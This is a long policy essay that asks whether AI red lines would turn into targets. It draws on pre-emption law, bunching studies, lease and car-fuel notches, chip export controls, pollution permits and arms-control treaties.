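In the United States, federal law can override state law and block lawsuits, which lawyers call pre-emption. In the 1980s, federal safety rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag, and sued the company for negligence. Under a savings clause in the relevant statute, meeting a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from ordinary liability. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim, five to four, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), because the regulator had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a duty to install airbags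 would have defeated that plan.

The court reached the opposite result two years later in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a boat whose engine had no propeller guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it. The engine's manufacturer argued that this decision protected it from a lawsuit over a passenger's death. The court unanimously disagreed, because the Coast Guard's decision not to require guards nationally did not forbid states from requiring them.

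These cases suggest that if a regulator leaves milder chatbots off a list of prohibitions because it hasn't decided what to do about them, state law can probably still apply. But a lawsuit may fail if the regulator deliberately lets companies choose how to design those chatbots and the lawsuit would remove that choice, even if the statute contains a savings clause. Drafters who want the list to be only a minimum should therefore make clear that leaving a use off it does not reflect a decision to protect that use.

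American politicians have tried to limit state AI laws without passing a comprehensive federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

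Congress could prohibit a short list of AI uses and bar states from regulating any others. If the bar also covered negligence claims, the chatbot's customer would lose his right to sue over a product that violated none of the federal prohibitions.

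## Whether regulatory minimums become targets

Companies may go as far as a list of prohibitions allows, even if the legislature makes clear that the list authorises nothing. Critics of AI red lines expect this, and it is the easiest of their four claims to measure, because economists have long counted the firms and taxpayers that end up just on the permitted side of a legal limit. There are often a great many, but in most of the well-documented cases they moved back to the limit from the forbidden side. Evidence that a limit led careful people to move closer to it is much harder to find.

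### How to measure bunching

Finding many factories just under a pollution limit proves little by itself, because some of them would have been there anyway. Researchers therefore measure bunching, which is the surplus of actors near the limit over the number expected if the limit didn't exist. They can't observe the expected number, so they estimate it by sorting the actors into narrow bands, setting aside the bands around the limit, and fitting a smooth curve to the rest. The curve shows roughly how many actors would have been in the excluded bands without the limit.

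Suppose a law forbids factories from emitting 100 tonnes or more of some pollutant a year. The table shows how many factories the curve predicts in each emissions band, along with two results researchers might find.

| Tonnes a year | Expected without the limit | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 42 | 42 | 36 |
| 80–89 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 90–99 | 38 | 70 | 70 |
| 100–109 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
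| 110–119 | 34 | 26 | 30 |

Both results have 70 factories just under the limit instead of 38, a surplus of 32, so an economist who looked only at the height of the peak couldn't tell them apart. In result A, all 32 came down from above the limit, while in result B only 16 did and the other 16 were cleaner factories whose emissions rose. If each band is 10 tonnes from the next, result A cuts total emissions by 400 tonnes a year and result B raises them by 20.

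Researchers usually rely on theory to decide the direction of the effect. A factory that emits 75 tonnes was already free to emit 95 before the law set a limit, so the law gives it no new reason to do so, and the simplest economic model predicts that its emissions will not rise. Critics who expect them to rise need another mechanism, such as compliance becoming an excuse that others accept.

The method is also poorly suited to detecting the drift that critics fear, because it assumes that actors far from the limit haven't moved. If a factory drifted from 20 tonnes to 60, it would change the curve and never appear in the surplus. A very careful AI developer that relaxed its standards could go undetected in the same way. Researchers learn more by studying what happens when a government introduces or moves a limit.

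*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews how the method spread from taxation to other fields as researchers gained access to official records. It distinguishes kinks, where the tax rate on each extra dollar of income rises, from notches, where the total tax jumps, so that earning one more dollar could cost someone hundreds. A red line is an extreme notch, since conduct that crosses it goes from legal to forbidden.

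### Leases just short of 90 per cent

A 1976 American accounting rule shows how hard companies will work to stay on the right side of a threshold. Leasing a plane for nearly all of its useful life is much the same commitment as borrowing money to buy it. The rule therefore required a company to record a leased plane as an asset, and the payments as a debt, if the lease met any of four tests. Two tests covered leases under which the company would end up owning the plane or could buy it cheaply. The other two covered leases that lasted at least 75% of the plane's life, or whose payments were worth at least 90% of its value. If a lease met none of the tests, the company left both the plane and the debt off its balance sheet and mentioned the payments only in the notes.

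Staff at the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, reviewed this rule for Congress in 2005, after the Enron accounting scandal. They pointed out that promising to pay 89% of an asset's value differs little economically from promising 90%, yet a company had to put the whole debt on its balance sheet at 90% and none of it at 89%. They described "a clustering of lease arrangements" whose terms approached the lines without crossing them. Lawyers, bankers, accountants and insurers helped companies design such leases, and the staff called this work an industry in its own right.

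The staff didn't publish a count of leases at each percentage, so their report can't show how large the surplus was. They did estimate that American companies owed about $1.25 trillion on leases left off their balance sheets, scaling up from a sample of 200 companies (the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random) to about 10,100. But that figure includes every operating lease that a company couldn't cancel, even ordinary leases nowhere near the lines, and it doesn't discount future payments. At the staff's illustrative 8% rate, ten equal yearly payments are worth about two-thirds of their total, which would reduce the figure to roughly $840 billion.

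Companies presumably trimmed most of the leases in the cluster from above the line to just below it. A company that wanted a plane for most of its life had a reason to trim the deal to 89%, but a company that needed one for two years gained nothing by stretching the lease to 74% of the plane's life. The rule failed to expose borrowing that companies wanted to hide, though it didn't make cautious borrowers reckless. Investors who relied on balance sheets could have mistaken a heavily committed company for a lightly committed one.

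The staff still considered the rule a significant improvement on earlier practice, under which companies hardly ever recorded a lease as a debt. They also said people would think much better of the rule if it applied to the kinds of leases that existed when accountants wrote it. Its numbers were sensible for those leases, but companies later changed how they wrote them.

In 2016 American standard-setters largely removed the notch. Companies now have to put nearly all leases of more than 12 months on their balance sheets, whatever percentage of the asset's value the payments cover. This created a new line at 12 months, but a company that needs a plane for 20 years can't easily keep its lease under that limit.

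### Cars that gained weight

Carmakers can place a product near a threshold even more precisely. The United States taxes inefficient cars in steps. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon escapes the Gas Guzzler Tax, while one rated just below that costs its maker $1,000. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that manufacturers adjusted ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment, both under this tax and on the fuel-economy labels that buyers see. To avoid the tax, a manufacturer had to make a car slightly more efficient, at least on the official test. It had no reason to make a 30-mpg car less efficient. This is bunching of the kind in result A, though a manufacturer that needs only another tenth of a mile per gallon will probably stop there.

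Japan's fuel-economy rules had a worse effect. The targets became easier in steps as cars got heavier, so a manufacturer could sometimes qualify for a weaker target by adding a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 configurations a year. They grouped the cars into 10-kilogram bands and found more than twice as many at each step as in the surrounding bands. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved too, which is strong evidence that manufacturers were choosing weights to qualify for easier targets.

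Ito and Sallee estimated that the policy had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese cars. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to anyone they hit. They roughly estimated that the added weight cost Japan about $1 billion a year. The cars moved from the better side of each step to the worse one, as critics of red lines would expect, but they did so because of an exemption. The government set weaker requirements for heavier cars, so manufacturers added weight. A flat limit on fuel consumption wouldn't have rewarded this.

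AI rules could create the same problem. If a law placed lighter duties on systems that keep a human in charge, a company might add a human who approves every decision without checking it.

Firms don't always respond to a threshold. Ito and Sallee mention research finding that livestock farms stayed small to avoid stricter federal rules, but other economists found no sign that factories changed their size to escape the Clean Air Act. Adding a little weight to a car is presumably much cheaper than running a factory at the wrong size.

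### What the Three Mile Island commission found

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. Its report is closer to what critics say about AI than the lease and car studies are, because it describes people who did only what the rules required but weren't trying to get round them.

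The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". The plant's training programme for operators met the regulator's requirements, but the commission called those standards "shallow" and "inadequate for responding to the accident", according to Time's *Energy*. The commission also thought the regulations had become so long and complicated that satisfying them took enormous effort, and that people in the industry had come to equate compliance with safety.

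The commission also criticised a preoccupation with the worst accidents. Engineers and regulators had thoroughly studied sudden, large breaks in reactor pipes, and many assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive anything smaller. The accident began with smaller faults that developed slowly, and containing them depended on operators making good decisions. A campaign that focuses on catastrophic AI could lead safety teams to make a similar assumption about ordinary failures.

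But a commission that investigates one accident can't show that operators would have trained harder without the regulations, and they might have trained less. The complaint about volume and complexity also doesn't apply to a list of five or ten red lines, which a developer could read in a few minutes. The commission wanted strict government standards rather than fewer rules, and it wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well. Before the end of 1979, nuclear companies had founded an institute to do this.

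### The chips Nvidia designed for China

The closest case to AI red lines dates from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI models. The limits were thresholds rather than red lines because exporters could apply for a licence, though officials would normally refuse one.

The main restriction covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing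 power but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of its more powerful H100, called the H800.

Neither new chip met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence. They were still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also restricted some weaker chips, and one of the new limits started at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

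The department took much longer than a day. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing score, but it read data from memory faster, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. Officials hadn't included memory speed in their scoring of chips. They required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and announced a few months later that they would grant such licences. In August the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

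In January 2026 the department went further and agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with scores below 21,000, if their memory speed was also below a set limit. This made Nvidia's H200 eligible for review, although it exceeds both of the limits in the 2022 rule. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the new limit, but it had already been on the market for over a year, so AMD didn't design it to fit. Officials may well have set the limit to fit existing products.

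The export rules support the critics' point that a company with skilled engineers and a large market at stake will design right up to a published limit and improve whatever the limit doesn't cover. But Nvidia lowered its chips' performance to meet the limit. Without the 2022 rule, it would have kept selling the A100 and H100 in China. Its customers there instead got chips with slower connections between them, and later chips with much less processing power. The episode offers no evidence that a limit led a cautious chipmaker to sell China something more powerful.

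### Plants that do better than their permits

Economists have repeatedly found that many American sewage works and paper mills discharge far less into rivers than their Clean Water Act permits allow. If every regulatory minimum became a target, these plants would discharge just under their limits.

Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, examined whether randomness in discharges explains overcompliance. A manager can't choose an exact level of pollution because rain, temperature and the condition of the bacteria that break down sewage all affect it. A plant that aimed for the limit would exceed it about half the time, so a manager who wants to stay legal has to aim lower.

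The size of the margin depends on how much the discharge varies. A common limit for sewage works is a monthly average of 30 milligrams of organic pollution per litre. Suppose a plant's monthly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. To break the limit in no more than one month in 20, the manager would need to aim for about 22. If the penalties are serious enough that the manager will accept only one violation in 100 months, the target falls to about 18. With better equipment that reduced the standard deviation to 2, the manager could aim for about 25 at the same one-in-100 risk.

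A manager whose plant averages 18 may therefore look public-spirited when they are only being careful. Some of that restraint would disappear as the plant became more predictable. The average may also be low because treatment equipment comes in fixed sizes, or because a process the plant installed to remove one pollutant also removes another.

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, studied how American pulp and paper mills responded when regulators punished violations. Mills that had broken their limits often cut their discharges by more than the law required. Mills already well within their permits also reduced their pollution after regulators fined others, which is the opposite of the ceiling effect.

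That result depends on the mills believing that regulators would catch violations. Mills have to measure their discharges and report them regularly, and a manager who falsifies a report commits a crime. Many of the AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted have no such means of detection. An AI developer that doubts anyone will detect a violation has less reason to stay well short of the line.

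The two water studies show that a company can face a precise legal limit for years without raising its pollution to that level, even when it has no duty like ALARP to keep reducing its risk. Neither study compares plants that had a limit with similar plants that had none, so they can't show how much pollution the permits prevented.

### A rule against making clean air dirtier

American air-pollution law had to deal directly with the worry that a minimum would become a target. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national standards that capped how much pollution the air could contain, but the air in much of the country was already far cleaner than the standards required. Under those standards alone, a power company could build where the air was clean and pollute it up to the legal limit.

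The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prevent this. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that the agency couldn't approve state plans that let clean air deteriorate significantly, because Congress had passed the Act to "protect and enhance" air quality. The Supreme Court split evenly the next year, which left the ruling in place. Congress wrote detailed rules into the Act in 1977.

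The rules allow pollution to rise by only a fixed amount above a baseline. For sulphur dioxide, the national standard at the time was a yearly average of 80 micrograms per cubic metre. In most clean areas the average could rise by 20, and in large national parks by only 2. From a baseline of 15, a town could go up to 35 but a park only to 17. The national standard still applied, so a town at 70 could rise only to 80. Anyone building a major new source of pollution also had to install the best available controls, even if pollution in the area was far below the limit.

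Some research supports the concern behind these rules. Ito and Sallee mention Becker and Henderson's finding that firms chose to locate in counties that met the air quality standards, which avoided the extra restrictions the Act imposes in counties that don't. This moved pollution towards places with cleaner air, although the individual firms may have been no dirtier than before.

The remedy also sets limits. Companies can treat the permitted increase in pollution as an allowance to use up, so the air may get worse in stages. The strictest requirements apply only to plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry. Many companies avoid these requirements by accepting a legally binding cap just below the threshold, and regulators call their plants "synthetic minor" sources. A rule meant to stop pollution from drifting up to a limit can therefore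 lead plants to cluster just below another one.

A similar rule for AI would stop developers from raising their risk all the way to a red line. In the earlier example, five developers ran risks of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and a line at 7 let total risk rise from 30 to 35 if everyone moved to it. If a second rule barred each developer from raising its own risk by more than 1, the worst result would be 3, 4, 6, 7 and 7, or 27 in total. The companion chatbot's maker then couldn't release a much pushier version just because it was still less persuasive than a human expert.

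Such a rule would be unfair in one respect, because the most careful developer would have the least freedom while a reckless rival could stay at 7. American air law avoids some of this by attaching the baseline to a place instead of a company. An AI regulator would also need to measure a baseline, and manipulation is much harder to measure than sulphur dioxide.

### Which AI red lines would attract a crowd

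Bunching just inside a limit is most likely when actors can measure their distance from it, adjust that distance easily and benefit from getting close. The problem is worse when the limit applies to a proxy for the harm, because a company can then comply while the harm continues. Random variation and serious penalties make bunching less likely. AI red lines differ greatly in these respects.

| Limit | Can an actor get gradually closer? | Does getting closer pay? | Likely bunching |
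|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Hardly, except by making human approval a formality | Perhaps, through a faster response | Low, apart from token human control |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | To some extent, with borderline images | For few reputable companies | Low |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes, as models learn more biology and chemistry | Yes, because the same knowledge has legitimate uses | Moderate |
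| Mass surveillance | Yes, by changing the number of people, places or days covered | Yes, for police forces and their suppliers | High |
| Superhuman persuasion | Yes, if a test compares the system with human experts | Yes, in sales, politics and advertising | High |
| The EU's computing threshold of 10²⁵ calculations | Yes, because a developer can plan the total before training | Yes, if it avoids the duties for systemic risk | High |

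The judgements in the table are inferences from chips, cars and leases, since nobody has measured bunching at an AI red line. The EU threshold would be the easiest to study. A developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ calculations almost as easily as Nvidia gave the H20 a score of 2,368. However, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, so the developer can't be sure that staying just under the number will help.

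Red lines on AI behaviour are more like water permits. Developers can't predict exactly what a model will do, so a company facing a heavy penalty for one prohibited answer would need a safety margin, which could make its model more cautious about many related requests. But the margin might shrink as developers learned to control their models better, just as a sewage works with better equipment could operate closer to its permit limit.

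Companies may not need to approach a vague line, because they can argue about where it is. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies' own commitments mostly tie loosely defined conditions to loosely defined responses. Clear numbers would make those commitments easier to enforce but also easier to design around. A regulator could make limits on persuasion harder to design around by testing for several kinds of manipulation and keeping some of the tests secret, so that a company couldn't tune its chatbot to fall just short of one published score.

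## Whether arms control ceilings legitimised what they allowed

Governments design around limits much as companies do, and they usually write the limits themselves. Alva Myrdal, a Swedish minister who spent twelve years at the disarmament talks in Geneva, thought this had corrupted arms control. Her book *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) described SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race", according to Kirkus's review. Kruzel, reviewing the book in *Slavic Review*, summarises her charge as one of conspiracy. She thought the two superpowers adopted half-measures that looked like progress but sustained the competition.

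States often built more of whatever a treaty allowed. Much of that growth might have happened anyway, in which case the treaty failed to prevent it but didn't cause it. Myrdal's charge depends on treaties having caused growth that would not otherwise have happened, and the critics' charge against AI red lines depends on a similar causal claim.

### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States and Britain at 525,000 tons each and Japan's at 315,000, with smaller quotas for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years. The treaty limited cruisers, the smaller ships that protected trade and scouted for the fleet, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could have.

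By 1939 the five countries had built 59 cruisers with 8-inch guns, most of them close to 10,000 tons. The typical cruiser of the First World War had been about half that size or smaller. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the military-affairs site GlobalSecurity, argues that the limit unintentionally became a minimum for designs as well as a maximum, and that a race to build these ships replaced the race to build battleships. StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, also describes the limit as having become a minimum.

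Britain's behaviour is the best evidence that the limit led navies to build larger cruisers. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes and couldn't afford that many large ones, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2019). At a conference in 1927 it proposed a separate class of light cruisers, limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, but by then it was already building ships of about 10,000 tons. Every navy could infer from the treaty how large its rivals' cruisers were likely to be, and none wanted to face them with weaker ships.

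The treaty was only partly responsible for the large cruisers. Britain's Hawkins class, designed during the war, already came close to 10,000 tons, and the United States wanted big ships that could cross the Pacific. Navies that couldn't build battleships also had money and shipyards to spare. Without the treaty, they would probably have spent more on battleships and less on cruisers.

A battleship race would have been much bigger than the cruiser race. The United States cancelled six battleships totalling nearly 260,000 tons, while its entire later fleet of 18 heavy cruisers came to about 180,000 tons. Congress might have refused to fund some of those battleships anyway, since voters were tired of military spending. But Naval Gazing (2018) credits the treaty with stopping the battleship race and cutting expenditure, despite extensive Japanese cheating.

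Governments then limited the number of heavy cruisers, which they had previously left open. The 1930 London treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, allowed the United States 18, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Britain and Japan had already built or started that many, so the treaty stopped them from adding more but did not reverse the buildup since 1922.

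### Nuclear tests go underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests could continue as long as no radioactive debris left the country. President Kennedy had wanted to ban them too, but seismologists couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how few nuclear weapons it could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

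To win over the Senate, Kennedy promised a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, which the military chiefs had made one of their four conditions for supporting the treaty. He also promised to maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing and improve the detection of foreign tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

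Eleven years later the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect at the end of March 1976. The table leaves out the moratorium of 1959 and 1960 and the years when the rules were changing. Other tallies differ slightly.

| Period | American tests | Per year | Soviet tests | Per year |
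|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58, before the moratorium | 188 | 24 | 82 | 10 |
| 1961–62, after the moratorium | 106 | 53 | 138 | 69 |
| 1964–73, under the Limited Test Ban | 389 | 39 | 174 | 17 |
| 1977–86, under the 150-kiloton limit | 169 | 17 | 212 | 21 |

Neither the 1950s nor 1961–62 is quite a fair baseline for judging the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Critics can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union tested more often in the decade after the treaty than in the 1950s, and that about 70% of all their tests came after 1962. But their programmes were still growing in the 1950s. Defenders can reply that both countries tested far less often than in 1961 and 1962, though many of the tests in those two years were ones that scientists had postponed during the earlier moratorium.

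The counts do show that the ban moved Soviet tests underground. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before 1963, and all of its nearly 500 later tests were underground. The United States had already conducted about 85 underground tests, most of them in 1962. Moving underground was not especially difficult. In 1964, American intelligence officials found that neither geology nor cost would prevent other countries from testing underground, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

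Without the treaty, the superpowers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere as well. France and China refused to sign, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty therefore increased underground testing mainly by moving tests there from the atmosphere. Kennedy's promise may have added some more, because any later president who tested less would have had to explain why to the military and the Senate. But nobody can separate those tests from the ones the laboratories would have wanted anyway.

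Whether the switch to underground testing was an improvement depends on what the treaty was for. It sharply reduced fallout, which had worried parents in 1963 because it left radioactive strontium in their children's teeth. But if the aim was to stop countries from developing new weapons, the switch achieved little, because they could do so almost as well with underground tests as with tests above ground. In 1988 other countries proposed extending the treaty to cover every environment, and the United States strongly opposed the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*.

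The 150-kiloton limit had less effect. Most American tests were already smaller than that, and missiles were becoming accurate enough to need less powerful warheads. Engineers could also test part of a larger weapon at reduced power. American testing fell after 1976 while Soviet testing rose a little, so it is hard to argue that the limit encouraged either country to test more.

The treaty encouraged the laboratories to hurry. It gave them nearly two years before the limit applied, and in the last months the United States exploded several devices of more than 200 kilotons. Without the deadline, the laboratories would presumably have spread some of these tests over a longer period. A long delay between agreeing on an AI red line and applying it might similarly encourage a developer to rush out a product before the prohibition takes effect.

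### More warheads on the same missiles

Myrdal's case centres on SALT I, the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement didn't cover bombers or limit warheads. Both countries could therefore expand their forces by putting several warheads on each missile, a technology known as MIRV.

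The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. This raised the number of warheads on those missiles from 550 to 1,650 without adding silos. By common estimates, the total across all US long-range forces rose from roughly 5,700 warheads in 1972 to about 9,200 in 1979, while the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to 5,000.

SALT I hardly caused the American increase. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States had not added launchers since 1967 and was already equipping its missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) before the agreement. SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit MIRVs. Both sides had proposed banning MIRVs in 1970, but the American proposal required inspections that Moscow wouldn't accept, and the Soviet proposal would have let the United States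 keep technology it had already tested.

The freeze did restrict the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. Another five years at that rate would have meant 1,000 more, each of which might later have carried several warheads. Instead the number fell slightly, to about 1,400 by 1979. The freeze may have made putting extra warheads on each remaining missile more attractive, but Soviet engineers would have wanted to catch up with American MIRVs anyway.

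Myrdal has a better argument in a companion treaty, signed the same day, that severely limited missile defences. One of the main American reasons for MIRVs had been to overwhelm such defences with more warheads than they could shoot down. The treaty made that reason much weaker, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. This is good evidence that neither government used the agreement as an opportunity to slow down, though it doesn't show that the agreement sped them up.

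Myrdal also objected to the level of the freeze. In *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, her 1982 Nobel lecture, she said experts generally thought about 400 missiles would be enough to deter an attack. The United States had 1,710 when it signed. A ceiling more than four times what those experts thought necessary could make a huge arsenal look like the product of careful agreement, even if it added no missiles.

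### What supporters had to promise

The treaties did produce some growth in a way that critics of AI red lines rarely mention. Presidents had to win support for limits by promising to spend more on what remained legal. Kennedy's promise of underground tests was one such deal. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for the SALT agreements depended on funding for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. When the Senate considered New START in 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads.

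In these negotiations, the military accepted a restriction in one place and asked for compensation elsewhere. That trade did not require anyone to believe that a weapon was good because it was legal. Some of the promised money would have come without the treaties, since every president wanted working submarines, so the promises are an upper limit on the spending the treaties added.

Something similar could happen with AI. A government might win an industry's support for red lines on nuclear launch and bioweapons by promising faster approval for everything else, or a ban on stricter state laws. The prohibition would then have led to permissive rules below the line, even if its drafters had carefully stated that silence did not mean approval. Campaigners could check the negotiating record for such promises before a treaty was signed.

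### What the ceilings made possible

Defenders of these treaties say that even a high ceiling makes an opponent more predictable. In the early 1960s, American officials feared a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. A country that knows its rival can build only so many launchers has less reason to prepare for the worst. SALT I also prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a "holding action" that gave negotiators time to work on a fuller agreement.

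Verification improved slowly. The United States didn't ratify the 150-kiloton limit until 1990, partly because officials couldn't agree on how to estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site. Inspectors were soon visiting missile bases as well, which would have been unthinkable when Kennedy asked for a handful of visits a year.

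The defenders' strongest evidence is that the ceilings fell over time. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the limit on each country's deployed long-range warheads fell from 6,000 under the 1991 START treaty to 2,200 and then 1,550. The world's nuclear stockpile also shrank, from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says that treaties "facilitated" this.

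The nuclear stockpile peaked more than a decade after SALT I, so ceilings alone didn't bring it down. The Cold War then ended, and both governments had less use for their weapons and less money to maintain them. The earlier treaties probably made later cuts easier to negotiate and check, but did nothing to guarantee them. SALT I committed the two governments only to further talks on reductions, whereas the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals required reductions from the start.

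Kruzel thought Myrdal's book oversimplified arms control by treating it as a struggle between light and darkness. He argued that countries combine arms control with new weapons because they cooperate and compete at the same time. If so, a country that adds weapons under a treaty isn't necessarily betraying it. But part of Myrdal's complaint still holds, because a public that hears "arms control" may expect fewer arms.

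Myrdal supported some partial measures. In *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967), she called the 1963 test ban "our greatest disarmament success so far", and in her Nobel lecture she supported a freeze on all types of weapons as a first step. But in 1967 she worried that the agreements then under discussion would leave the superpowers "unhampered", and she suspected that they had begun to "cash in on their liberty" by building missile defences. The superpowers limited those defences five years later, which closed at least one of the gaps that alarmed her.

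### After New START

If ceilings keep arsenals large by making them look acceptable, removing a ceiling should at least not make arsenals grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026.

The number of deployed warheads Russia declared under the treaty fell from 1,796 in September 2016 to 1,326 in March 2020. By September 2022 it had risen to 1,549, one below the limit of 1,550 that took effect in 2018, while the United States declared 1,420. The rise after 2020 fits what critics predict, but Russia was replacing old missiles with new ones that could carry more warheads, and without a limit it could have continued past 1,550. Russia stopped sharing data in 2023. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an American report saying that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024.

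Before New START expired, Russia offered to observe its main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Both supporters and opponents of the treaty assumed it had been holding warhead numbers down. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, formerly the chief American negotiator of the treaty, warned senators that Russia could quickly get ahead in loading more warheads onto its missiles. FDD's *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a tougher policy, welcomed the chance to strengthen American forces against Russia and China.

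Supporters and critics of the ceiling disagreed about whether the restraint was worth having, but none of them seem to have expected arsenals to shrink once the ceiling was gone. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ceiling was keeping them large.

The United States and Russia can expand their arsenals quickly because SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile. Each Minuteman III now carries one warhead but was designed for three, as TWZ points out. The United States has about 400 of them deployed, so in principle it could add up to 800 warheads without building a missile. Russia could add hundreds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

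No rapid buildup immediately followed the end of New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Bulletin's estimate for March, which Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* reproduces in Russian, implies about 1,600 warheads on Russian land-based and submarine missiles. That is close to the old limit, although the estimate doesn't follow the treaty's counting rules.

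The politics have been less reassuring. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that six months after the treaty expired, the two governments still weren't negotiating, because Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The Bulletin also connects American, British and French decisions to increase their arsenals with Russia's weapons programmes and nuclear threats. The treaty's expiry may have been only one of several causes of the American decision. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement.

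Less than a year is too short to measure much, because governments take years to build missiles and would try to hide some of what they do with warheads. Still, events so far are more consistent with the ceiling having restrained both countries than with it having encouraged them.

### Bans without a number

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows its members no chemical weapons, so a country can't defend a small stock of sarin by saying it is well below the limit. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, which brought the total destroyed by all members to more than 72,000 tonnes.

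But the convention has exemptions. Police may use riot-control agents such as tear gas on protesters, even though armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Negotiators banned them in war because they feared that an army might mistake tear gas for a deadlier chemical weapon and retaliate with one.

Police forces had used tear gas for decades before the convention exempted this use, but the exemption might still have made the practice harder to object to. A police chief can point out that a treaty against chemical weapons expressly allows tear gas, which is a much stronger defence than the Lotus principle. Nobody has shown that this argument led police to use more tear gas.

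The exemption for law enforcement also turned out to extend beyond tear gas. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 hostages, and the gas killed over 120 of them. Governments argued for years about whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed this. In 2021 its members decided, over Russia's objections, that police may not use such drugs in aerosol form.

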